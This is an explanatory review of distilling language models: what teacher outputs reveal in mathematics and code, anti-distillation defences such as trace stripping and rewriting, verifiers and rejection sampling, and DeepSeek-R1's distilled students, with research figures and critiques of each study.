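In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) scored form and content separately. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for an answer in JSON. The texts were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents converted to text, and meeting transcripts. The table shows results for three of the models.

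| Model | Output fits the schema | Individual values correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |

An answer that breaks the schema gets no credit for its values, but GPT-5.4 broke the schema so rarely that this explains less than one of the 20 points it lost on values. Answers with more values are also less likely to be entirely right. If each value has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with three values will be entirely right only about half the time. Schematron, which has 8 billion weights, nearly matches GPT-5.4 on form but is almost seven points behind on values.

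The scoring is so strict that a model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the reference answer has "American", so some of the errors are harmless. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and they work for a firm with its own model in the ranking. The benchmark tests data extraction, not function calls, in which a model sends instructions to other software. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which also scores validity and correctness separately, reports that changing the prompting strategy can shift errors from one to the other. Someone training a student model who checks only validity could therefore mistake such a shift for progress.

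Software can also enforce a valid format without learning. In constrained decoding, a program checks the model's output as it is generated and blocks every token that would break the schema. This method can't determine whether the customer wanted a table for two or for four.

### Personal style is harder

Students easily copy the style of chatbots, which write in much the same voice to everyone. An ordinary person's style is less regular. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) asked six models to imitate 400 everyday authors. For each new text, a model received five samples of the author's writing and a summary of what to say. The researchers then used classifiers trained on human writing to judge whether the imitation and the author's original text came from the same person.

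| Kind of writing | Judged the same author, with five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The right-hand column covers only four of the six models. The high score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because models did nearly as well without seeing any of the author's work. News has strong conventions that a model already knows, and the summary also reveals the author's usual subject. On blogs, the samples roughly doubled the score, but it was still very low. This is probably because a blogger's habits, such as a favourite joke or an odd use of punctuation, appear only now and then. Five samples therefore contain few of them and don't show when the writer would use them.

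Giving the models between two and ten samples made little difference. But Wang and colleagues put the samples in the prompt and deliberately did not fine-tune the models, so they tested imitation from examples rather than distillation. A student model trained on thousands of one person's posts might do much better.

### Why a familiar style misleads raters

Readers can see headings and a confident tone at a glance, but they have to work through a solution to find out whether it is right. Judging an answer by its appearance is a reasonable shortcut with human writers, because those who write clear, well-organised answers often know the subject. The shortcut is unreliable with distilled models, because a student model can learn the appearance from a hundred examples and may need thousands more to learn the substance. The crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT highly in 2023 were judging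 answers for which this shortcut was unreliable.

Automated judges can also favor style over correctness. Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare their two Llama 3 models' answers to GSM8K problems. It preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's 0.24% of the time, although the mathematics-tuned model solved three times as many problems. But on questions that required several look-up steps, it preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

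A scoring guide can make a model seem to have stopped learning when it hasn't. Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on growing sets of forum answers and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Grades did not improve when the data increased sixteen-fold, and the researchers took this as a sign that quantity alone matters little. But under the guide, an answer that was clear, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organised earned a 5, and only answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists could earn a 6. The guide also had no instruction to check whether answers were true, so a model could have kept learning without any change in its grade.

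## What do a model's answers reveal in mathematics and in code?

Every answer reveals a teacher's style, but the teacher's method for solving a problem is visible only if it writes the solution down. How much of the solution an ordinary answer includes depends on the subject. Output leakage is how much a teacher's outputs reveal of what a student needs to behave the same way on new questions. Mathematics and code may be easy to copy because their answers have high output leakage. A worked solution sets out its steps, and a program is a complete method.

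### A limit on what one answer can teach

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit halves the number of possibilities. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), a study of auditors who question a model to check whether it treats groups of people unfairly, measures leakage this way. If an auditor starts with 1,000 candidate models and the answers fit only 20 of them, they have revealed log₂(1,000 / 20) ≈ 5.64 bits about which model is answering.

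The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what one response can reveal. Write T for the teacher, which the student's trainer does not know, and R for its response to a given question. The information that R provides about T is

I(T; R) = H(R) − H(R | T).

H(R) is how unpredictable the response is to someone who knows the question but not the teacher. H(R | T) is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who also knew the teacher completely. Some unpredictability usually remains because models usually choose their words partly at random. Since H(R | T) can't be less than zero, the information a student can get about the teacher from a response can't exceed H(R).

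Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. Even if all 1,000 numbers seem equally likely beforehand, the answer carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information. If each token carries 1 bit, a derivation of 300 tokens carries up to 300 bits, thirty times as much. The 1-bit rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends on how well the student could already predict the text.

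These figures are upper limits and do not measure useful content. A string of 300 random digits carries almost 1,000 bits but teaches no mathematics. In a real derivation, some of the bits come from random choices. For example, a 70:30 choice between "so" and "therefore" carries 0.88 bits, but a student that already knows the odds learns nothing from it. Many other bits reflect wording that doesn't affect the method.

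A student could still learn from many answers, even though each one can carry only a little information. A thousand bare answers could carry up to 10,000 bits, as much as 33 of these derivations. But the student would have to find a method that produces all those numbers, and the numbers offer little help in finding it.

### A number, a derivation and a program

Suppose a teacher model is asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are multiples of 3 or 5. The answer is 466. A student model given only "466" can't tell how the teacher reached it. A derivation might state that there are 333 multiples of 3 and 199 multiples of 5, that 66 numbers are multiples of both and so are counted twice, and that 333 + 199 − 66 = 466. A student that learns this method can answer the same question about 4 and 7.

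If a user asks for a program instead, the teacher might write a few lines that check each number and count those divisible by 3 or 5. Anyone can then change the 3 and the 5 to answer the new question. A working program always includes a method, whereas in mathematics the teacher can give a correct answer without one.

However, this only shows that a program reveals more than a bare number. A full derivation also contains a method, and the ceiling is no reason to expect less from it than from a program of the same length. A finished program shows what the computer should do, but not how its author thought of the approach or which other approaches failed. In competitive programming, where a correct program can still be too slow, finding the approach is often the hard part. A reasoning trace should therefore help a student with difficult programming problems as well as with mathematics.

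A bare number still has one important use, because a trainer can check the student's own attempts against it.

### One small teacher and three kinds of access

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, compared what students learn from different access modes. They made a mathematics teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, on the 7,473 worked solutions in the training set of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its score on the test rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students all started from the same base model as the teacher. The team made a code teacher from that base model in a similar way, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

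| What the student learned from | Mathematics score | Mathematics, gap recovered | Code, gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 token scores | 8.8% | 12% | 46% |
| All token scores | 26.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Answers written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% | 100% |

In the last row, the mathematics student learned from 2,000 solutions. It gained 39.0 points (43.0 − 4.0) out of a possible 40.6 (44.6 − 4.0), or 96% of the gap.

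Text taught the student more than a complete set of scores did, even though text is the noisier signal, because the scores came from different places. The students in the first two rows were trained on the teacher's scores at positions in the prompts, never along a solution the teacher had written. They could learn how the teacher predicted the rest of a question, but not how it solved one. Nie and colleagues point out that scores collected along the teacher's own solutions would be as good as the text. Their result is therefore evidence for the value of worked solutions and doesn't show that text is better than scores in general.

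The top 20 scores have a further weakness, which Nie and colleagues describe exactly. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so 151,916 of them stay hidden. If the provider returns only relative scores, the trainer knows that no hidden token scores higher than the twentieth, but not how much probability the hidden tokens have between them. Their largest possible share is

U = M·e^τ / (Z + M·e^τ),

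where M is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest visible score, and Z is the sum of e^score over the visible tokens. On the mathematics teacher, U averaged 91% with 20 visible scores and was still 81% with 100. This is a worst case, in which every hidden token ties with the lowest visible one. The share that the hidden tokens really had averaged about 18%.

The mathematics student in the first row learned from probabilities scaled to the visible tokens, which included most of the tokens to which the teacher gave high probability. It still learned little mathematics, solving 8.8% of the problems, compared with 26.9% for the student trained on every score. On general text, it matched the teacher's probabilities almost as well as that student, closing 98.4% of the distance to the teacher, compared with 99.0%.

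Most of the 12% might come from extra training of any kind rather than from the top 20 scores. As a control, Nie and colleagues trained a student on encyclopedia text without the teacher, and its mathematics score rose to 7.4%, which is 8% of the gap. However, a different way of using the top 20 scores recovered 28% of the gap, although that student also trained on encyclopedia text. The share recovered evidently depends on the training method as well as on the access mode.

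### Does code leak more in this experiment?

Nie and colleagues argue that copying mathematical reasoning requires worked solutions, whereas coding ability is easier to copy from token scores alone. In their comparison, students recovered 7% of the mathematics gap from the top scores and 15% from all the scores, compared with 46% and 44% in code. But those mathematics students trained on encyclopedia text. Students that trained on mathematics questions recovered 12% and 56%, which are fairer figures to compare with code.

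The comparisons between mathematics and code may still not be fair enough, because Nie and colleagues do not state which prompts they used to collect the scores for code. If they used programming problems, students learned much more from the top scores in code than in mathematics, but slightly less from the full scores. If they used unrelated text, code would have a large advantage. Students trained on written answers came close to their teachers in both domains.

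The code test is also small, with only 200 problems. The base model solved 2.0% of them and the teacher, which learned from 374 problems, solved 29.0%, a gap of 54 problems. The students in the first two rows differ by about one problem. No code student was trained without the teacher as a control, so part of the 46% could again come from extra training. The student that learned from written programs used the teacher's answers to the same 374 problems the teacher had trained on. If the teacher largely repeated its training data in those answers, as it may have, the student received something close to the original data.

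The conditions in this experiment made copying easy, because the student and teacher had the same design, size and starting weights. When Nie and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to teach one with 0.6 billion, students that saw only the top scores matched the teacher's probabilities less well than a student trained without the teacher, though that trial did not measure any skill. The experiment with matched models is good evidence that a few thousand written solutions can transfer nearly all of a recently taught skill to a student nearly identical to the teacher, but weak evidence that answers in code reveal more than answers in mathematics.

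### Taking the worked steps away

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang removed the working from the teacher's answers before training a new student on them. The teacher wrote full responses, and a program then kept only the final answer for mathematics, the function body without explanatory comments for code, and the closing paragraph for open-ended requests.

The two domains appear to differ clearly. The student's score on MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. On HumanEval+, a test of short Python functions, it scored 93.9%, slightly above the 91.5% scored by the student that had seen the full answers. Jiang suggests that a program "embodies the solution logic", so a student can learn from it without an explanation.

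The student's scores before any distillation change how this should be interpreted. In the table, "stripped" means the program had removed the working. The conversation test is scored from 1 to 10.

| Test | Student before distillation | After full answers | After stripped answers | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 67.8% | 31.4% | 78.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 94.5% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 98.8% |
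| Conversation | 8.04 | 8.20 | 7.74 | 8.44 |

Training on the teacher's full answers did not improve the student in either mathematics or code. It solved three fewer of the 500 mathematics problems and five fewer of the 164 programming problems than before. The 37 points it lost in mathematics when the working was removed from the answers were points it already had before training. The bare answers taught the student not to work through problems, although it could. This loss is serious for anyone who trains on bare answers, but it does not measure how much mathematics a worked solution would have taught.

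The code result is even less informative. The student could already solve 155 of the 164 problems and the teacher could solve 162, so there were only seven problems' worth of skill left to copy. Jiang also removed much less from the programs than from the mathematical solutions. He deleted the comments, which left a complete method in every example. An equivalent removal would have deleted the program and left only its output. The student plausibly kept its skill because it still saw working programs, but this would probably have happened whether or not programs reveal more than derivations.

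The same problem affects the other eight protections that Jiang tried. He used a second model to paraphrase the answers, cut them off at a fixed length, or replaced up to 30% of them with plausible wrong ones. Students trained on these answers scored between 63.4% and 69.4% in mathematics, and he concluded that the protections barely work. But the student trained on unprotected answers had learned no mathematics, so the protections had no gain to prevent.

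### What removing the working costs users

Removing the working in this way would also remove it for a provider's paying customers. When Jiang ran the teacher's stripped answers through the same tests, the teacher's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 12.6% on MATH-500, but only from 98.8% to about 91.5% on HumanEval+.

Jiang attributes the fall in mathematics scores to the loss of the reasoning. That explanation is doubtful, because the teacher had already finished reasoning when the program removed the steps, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. To find the answer, the program searched for markers such as "the answer is", an equals sign or a box. It may often have kept the wrong fragment, or one in a form that the test's marking software could not match.

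If so, many of the student's 3,000 mathematics training examples would also have ended in a wrong or garbled answer, and the fall to 31.4% would reflect both missing steps and bad answers. A cleaner extraction might have done less harm to both customers and the student. But customers would still have been unable to follow and check a solution, which is why many of them ask.

### Hiding and summarising traces

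Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide the reasoning trace or show only a summary, which removes less than Jiang did, because customers still receive the full reply. Jiang ran the teacher with its separate reasoning mode off, so the steps he removed were part of the reply, and a provider that hides only the trace leaves those steps in place. How much this protects the model probably depends on how hard the problem is. Nie and colleagues' student recovered 96% of the gap from short written solutions to school problems, the kind that a reply often contains anyway. On a competition problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens of attempts, checks and corrections, while the reply may include only the approach that worked. A student that sees only the reply would learn what a good solution looks like, but less about how to search for one.

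A summary reveals something between the two. It can't carry more information about the teacher than the trace it came from, because processing an output never adds information about its source. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule for token scores. They measure how much information a model's scores carry about the preceding text beyond what the correct next token already reveals, and show that multiplying the scores by a fixed matrix can reduce that information but not increase it. They then train such a matrix to remove as much of it as possible while keeping the correct token likely.

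The rule does not establish how much of the useful content a summary removes. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) assume that summaries can prevent distillation. But they trained their students on original and rewritten traces, not on summaries, so the experiment does not test the protection that providers use most.

### Rewriting traces without removing much

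The goal of rewriting a trace is to keep it useful to readers while making it worse as training data. Ding and colleagues remove the teacher's self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and move each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it.

The first change follows from the way supervised fine-tuning works. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability p, and gives any other token i a probability pᵢ, then the squared size of the correction to its scores is

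(1 − p)² + the sum of pᵢ² over the other tokens.

Suppose the student is choosing between two tokens. If it gives the teacher's token a probability of 95%, the squared correction is 0.005. If it gives that token 5%, the squared correction is about 1.8, or about 360 times as large. Ding and colleagues found that students gave words like "Hmm" and "Wait" unusually low probabilities throughout training. These words therefore strongly influence what the student learns, although they contain little of the reasoning. They may still matter to the reasoning, because a teacher often writes "Wait" just before it checks a step, and a student that learns to write the word may also learn to check.

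The second change puts a result before the steps that lead to it. For 17 × 24, the altered trace would start with the total, 408, and then give the products 340 and 68 as the reason. A human reader loses nothing, and mathematicians often state a result before they prove it. But a model can do only limited computation per token, and a student that learned this order would have to produce 408 before writing down the products that make it easy to find.

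Ding and colleagues trained students of several sizes on 17,000 original traces and on rewritten versions of them. Each cell shows the score in per cent after training on the original traces, then on the rewritten ones.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.6 → 59.1 | 15.0 → 8.8 | 12.2 → 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.1 → 70.9 | 21.0 → 12.3 | 36.6 → 27.8 |
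| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 → 82.3 | 43.8 → 25.8 | 55.6 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7 → 89.7 | 54.2 → 46.9 | 71.0 → 62.4 |

Rewriting the traces lowered every student's scores in mathematics and code, and lowered their graduate-level science scores by 4 to 11 points. The loss in code contradicts the simplest version of the idea that a program contains everything a student needs, because the two training sets had the same final answers, including the programs, and differed only in their traces.

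These results do not show whether mathematics or programming depends more on the trace. The students lost a larger share of their original score on AIME, a hard mathematics test, than in programming, but a smaller share on MATH-500, an easier one. The 14-billion-weight student, for example, lost 41% of its score on AIME, 21% in programming and 9% on MATH-500.

*OpenThoughts* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.8% on MATH-500, 15.0% on AIME 2024 and 36.2% on older LiveCodeBench problems before training. These scores are only a rough guide to the student's starting point, because the two groups' tests may differ in detail. If they apply, the original traces taught the student a good deal of mathematics and almost no programming, while the rewritten traces left it where it began on MATH-500 and below its starting point on AIME and in programming. The loss in code would then be damage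 to an existing skill, like the loss in mathematics that Jiang observed. This explanation does not obviously fit a longer run, in which a different student with 7 billion weights, trained on 114,000 traces, scored 42.0% in programming with the originals and 30.9% with the rewritten ones.

The rewriting removed very little text. Ding and colleagues divided the original traces into pieces and looked for a close match to each one. The rewritten traces contained a match for 91% of the pieces, while summaries contained one for only 18%. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals. The students' losses must therefore come mainly from the form and order of the steps, rather than from a lack of information.

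### Other tests of altered traces

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained the last layer of a teacher to make its intermediate steps differ as much as possible from what several small stand-in students would have predicted, while also training it to keep its final answers correct. Text that students find harder to predict has a higher information ceiling, but this text is meant to teach them less. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, Li and colleagues reported that students became far less accurate while the teacher did as well as before, or better.

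Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, found nonsensical tokens and stray translated words in the traces when they reproduced the method. They also report that the teacher performed worse. If a student learns badly from partly broken text, that is little evidence of how students learn from ordinary solutions.

To avoid broken text, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had an assistant model rewrite each trace to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 74.9% on GSM8K after training on the original traces, 13.6% after the rewritten ones and 6.1% after bare answers. Training on coherent traces with correct answers was thus almost as ineffective as training without traces. As in Jiang's experiment, the student trained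 on bare answers may have scored low because it learned nothing from them or because it learned to skip its working. Stronger students lost more, which Ma and colleagues attribute to their being better at learning the corrupted pattern.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay instead altered the style of the reasoning by adjusting the teacher's internal activity while it wrote. They pushed it towards informal thinking aloud, irrelevant digressions, false starts that it later corrected, or dense technical jargon. This clearly harmed students' performance in school and competition mathematics, but the effect was much weaker on multiple-choice tests, where a student can sometimes choose the right option without a full solution. The result does not necessarily conflict with Jiang's finding that rewording answers makes no difference, because his student had gained nothing from the original wording, and a digression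 or a false start changes the course of a solution as well as its wording.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose giving altered traces only to users whom a provider suspects of copying. Legitimate customers would then get altered traces only if the provider wrongly suspected them. They assume that a detector exists and do not examine how often it would make that mistake.

The useful part of a trace may also be small. In earlier research, a few sentences of a trace influenced the answer far more than the rest. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) builds on that research with a method that alters these influential sentences, and students trained on the altered traces did worse than those trained on the originals. If this holds widely, a long derivation could have a ceiling of several hundred bits while most of what a student needs is in a few lines.

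Most of this evidence concerns mathematics. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which propose two more protections, both test them on GSM8K, competition mathematics and multiple-choice academic questions. *Answer-then-Edit* explains that it uses these tests because good results on them require high-quality reasoning traces. That makes the tests suitable for showing that a protection works, but it also means that researchers have mostly measured the effect of damaged traces in subjects where they expected it to be large. For code, the main evidence comes from Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which the trace mattered even though the student could read the whole program.

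## How does checking answers by machine make copying easier?

A computer can often check answers in mathematics and code, by comparing a number with a known result or running a program on test cases. Researchers call such a procedure a verifier, and it could make copying easier in four ways. First, the trainer can remove the teacher's mistakes from the training data. Second, the trainer can ask the teacher a hard question many times and keep only the answers that pass. Third, the trainer can score students on new questions with little effort, to find out which data and settings work. Fourth, the student can keep improving without the teacher through reinforcement learning, by attempting problems and learning from the result of the check.

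Developers use verifiers in all these ways. But student models can learn a lot even from a strong teacher's wrong answers, which suggests that filtering out wrong answers is not the main benefit of verifiers.

### Rejection sampling

Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. If a trainer requests eight answers to one problem, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and on average 2.4 are correct. In rejection sampling, the trainer keeps the answers that a verifier marks correct and discards the rest. With a perfect verifier, this produces an entirely correct dataset from a teacher that is usually wrong, but it takes more queries.

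The 94% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If the teacher always solved three problems in ten and never solved the other seven, its average would also be 30%, but eight attempts would be no better than one. Real teachers fall between these two cases. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, the model solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. With a 79.8% chance on every problem, it would almost certainly have solved them all in 64 independent attempts, but it never solved the remaining 10%.

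Verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose the teacher writes programs, again with 30% of them right, and the tests are weak enough to pass 10% of the wrong ones. Of eight programs, 2.4 are right on average and 5.6 are wrong, and 0.56 of the wrong ones pass. The trainer keeps 2.96 programs, and about 19% of those are wrong. More generally, if the teacher is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers in the dataset is

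(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

When the same weak tests are used to filter a teacher's answers, about 1% of the answers in the resulting dataset are wrong if the teacher is right 90% of the time, but 66% are wrong if it is right 5% of the time. Weak tests therefore help least on the hardest problems, where the teacher is rarely right and the trainer has the greatest need for filtering.

### Proofs, numbers and unit tests

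The value of f depends on what the verifier examines. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A wrong proof can't pass unless the checking program has a fault, so f is practically zero. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Most proofs, however, are in ordinary mathematical prose, which such a program can't check. DeepSeek left proofs out of its reinforcement learning questions because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

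A numerical check is weaker because it examines only the result, so a solution with two errors that cancel out will pass. A lucky guess can also pass, and this is more likely when there are fewer possible answers. A random guess is right once in 1,000 times on an AIME problem and once in four on a question with four options. If a teacher reasoned soundly on 30% of its attempts and guessed on the rest, guesses would make up about 0.2% of the accepted AIME answers but 37% of the accepted multiple-choice answers. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions for reinforcement learning were all multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so its check in science was much weaker than its check in mathematics.

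Numerical checks can also reject correct answers, for example when the model writes 0.5 and the reference answer is 1/2. DeepSeek used algebra software to compare expressions, which avoids many of these errors. A trainer who is building a dataset needs only one more query to replace a wrongly rejected answer, but in reinforcement learning the error penalises the student for a correct answer.

Unit tests run a program on a sample of the possible inputs. For example, a program that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 below a given limit should return 466 for a limit of 1,000. If that is the only test, a program that always prints 466 will also pass. Tests with other limits would catch it, but no finite set of tests rules out every fault. Still, a program that passes twenty varied tests gives better evidence of a sound method than a solution that arrives at one correct number.

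Good tests take work to produce. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. This procedure favours tests for mistakes that earlier programmers made, and a model may make different ones.

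### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

DeepSeek used rejection sampling on a large scale. Its training set had 804,745 samples, including 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,395 in logic and 10,124 in science. The other 177,812 covered general requests such as creative writing and open-ended questions. A typical mathematics sample was about 6,100 tokens long and a typical code sample about 7,400, compared with 1,400 for a general request.

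DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning samples by drawing several responses to each question from an intermediate version of the model and keeping only the correct ones. It checked many of the responses with fixed rules. For others, it used a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with the reference answer, which is less reliable than running a program. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so samples included writing, translation, factual questions and some software engineering. Some of these came from DeepSeek-V3's own training data.

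It then trained six smaller models on the full set by supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond, science | LiveCodeBench, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
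| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The small students came closer to the teacher in mathematics than in programming. The one with 7 billion weights reached 70% of DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME but 57% of its score on LiveCodeBench. For the Qwen student with 32 billion weights, the figures were 91% and 87%. The smallest student outscored GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%) on AIME but was far behind both in programming. The training set had nearly twice as many mathematics samples as code samples, so these results don't establish that programming is harder to copy.

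They also don't show how much the checking contributed. To measure that, DeepSeek would have had to train a student on the same number of unchecked responses and compare the two students.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a verifier to train a model without a teacher. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for following the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

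The training method scores each attempt against the others at the same question:

score of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

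*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) points out that a model must already have some chance of success before rewards for correct answers can teach it anything. This is a serious obstacle for weak models. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. But it can learn from a teacher's solution even if it would never have found the answer itself.

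DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B, training one copy on the teacher's samples and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

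Distillation was better on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 in programming. DeepSeek concluded that small models that rely on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones. That conclusion is reasonable for a developer who already has a strong teacher, but the comparison leaves out the computing power used to train the teacher, a model with 671 billion weights that got its own skill from reinforcement learning with verifiers.

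A model's initial knowledge, as well as its size, evidently affects whether it can learn from a verifier through reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights failed to improve meaningfully on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But a different model with 7 billion weights, which its developer had specialised for mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions.

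The six students had no reinforcement learning after distillation, although DeepSeek expected it could improve them substantially. The development of DeepSeek-R1 gives some idea of what combining the two can do. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write solutions, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had human annotators and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on a few thousand of these examples, which amounts to distilling R1-Zero into the model it came from. The peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores at each stage. After fine-tuning, the new model scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%, and further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning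 brought the finished model to 79.8%. Its programming score rose from 57.5% after the first fine-tuning to 65.9% in the finished model, compared with R1-Zero's 50.0%.

The student overtook its teacher on both tests, narrowly in mathematics and clearly in programming. The later stages also added new training data, so we can't attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning. Still, a verifier gives a student a way to surpass its teacher that the teacher's answers alone don't. Guo and colleagues believe that the keys to unlocking reasoning in pretrained models are hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power.

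Cetin and colleagues kept the comparison but gave the teacher a different task. They gave a teacher with 7 billion weights both the question and its correct solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting the two. The teacher's reward was higher when the explanation made the solution more probable to a student model, and lower when a student given only the question would have assigned the explanation's steps a low probability. Without that penalty, the teacher could have earned a high reward by repeating the solution.

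Students with 32 billion weights trained on 17,000 of these explanations, unfiltered and unedited. They averaged 73.2% across AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, compared with 71.5% for students trained on filtered and edited traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. With only 1,000 examples, the averages were 71.4% and 65.6%, respectively. Cetin and colleagues also report that in a domain the teacher had not trained on, its explanations produced better students than direct reinforcement learning with that domain's own reward.

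This supports DeepSeek's finding that a student can do better with a teacher than with a verifier alone. It also shows that known answers can be used for more than filtering. The trainer still needed 17,000 problems with correct solutions, but gave the solutions to the teacher in advance instead of using them to check its work afterwards.

### Learning from wrong answers

If a verifier helped mainly by removing mistakes, a student trained on mistakes should learn little. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They began with ordinary distillation, training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 checked traces from DeepSeek-R1.

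| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 16.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
| AMC 2023, easier competition mathematics | 67.5 | 85.0 | 17.5 |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 47.6 | 60.3 | 12.7 |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics problems | 84.8 | 90.8 | 6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 48.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 |

On AIME, the student closed about 63% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1, if the teacher's published score is comparable. DeepSeek's own student of this size would have closed about 89% from the same starting point, but it used 47 times as many samples. The student's size probably mattered too, because a 7-billion-weight student in the *OpenThoughts* series gained nothing on AIME from a dataset of 17,000 examples.

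The student gained less in code than on AIME, but it also had less room to improve. In another run, Li and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher and 7,000 examples. The student's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 48.9% to 57.5%, closing 84% of the gap to the teacher's 59.1%. On OlympiadBench, the student closed 92% of the gap.

For the main experiment, they took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and damaged them in various ways. They also collected an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on each set of traces. The scores below are averages over the four mathematics tests. The last column gives each student's gain as a share of the gain from undamaged traces, calculated before rounding.

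| Training data | Average score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | — |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | 100% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1 | 73% |
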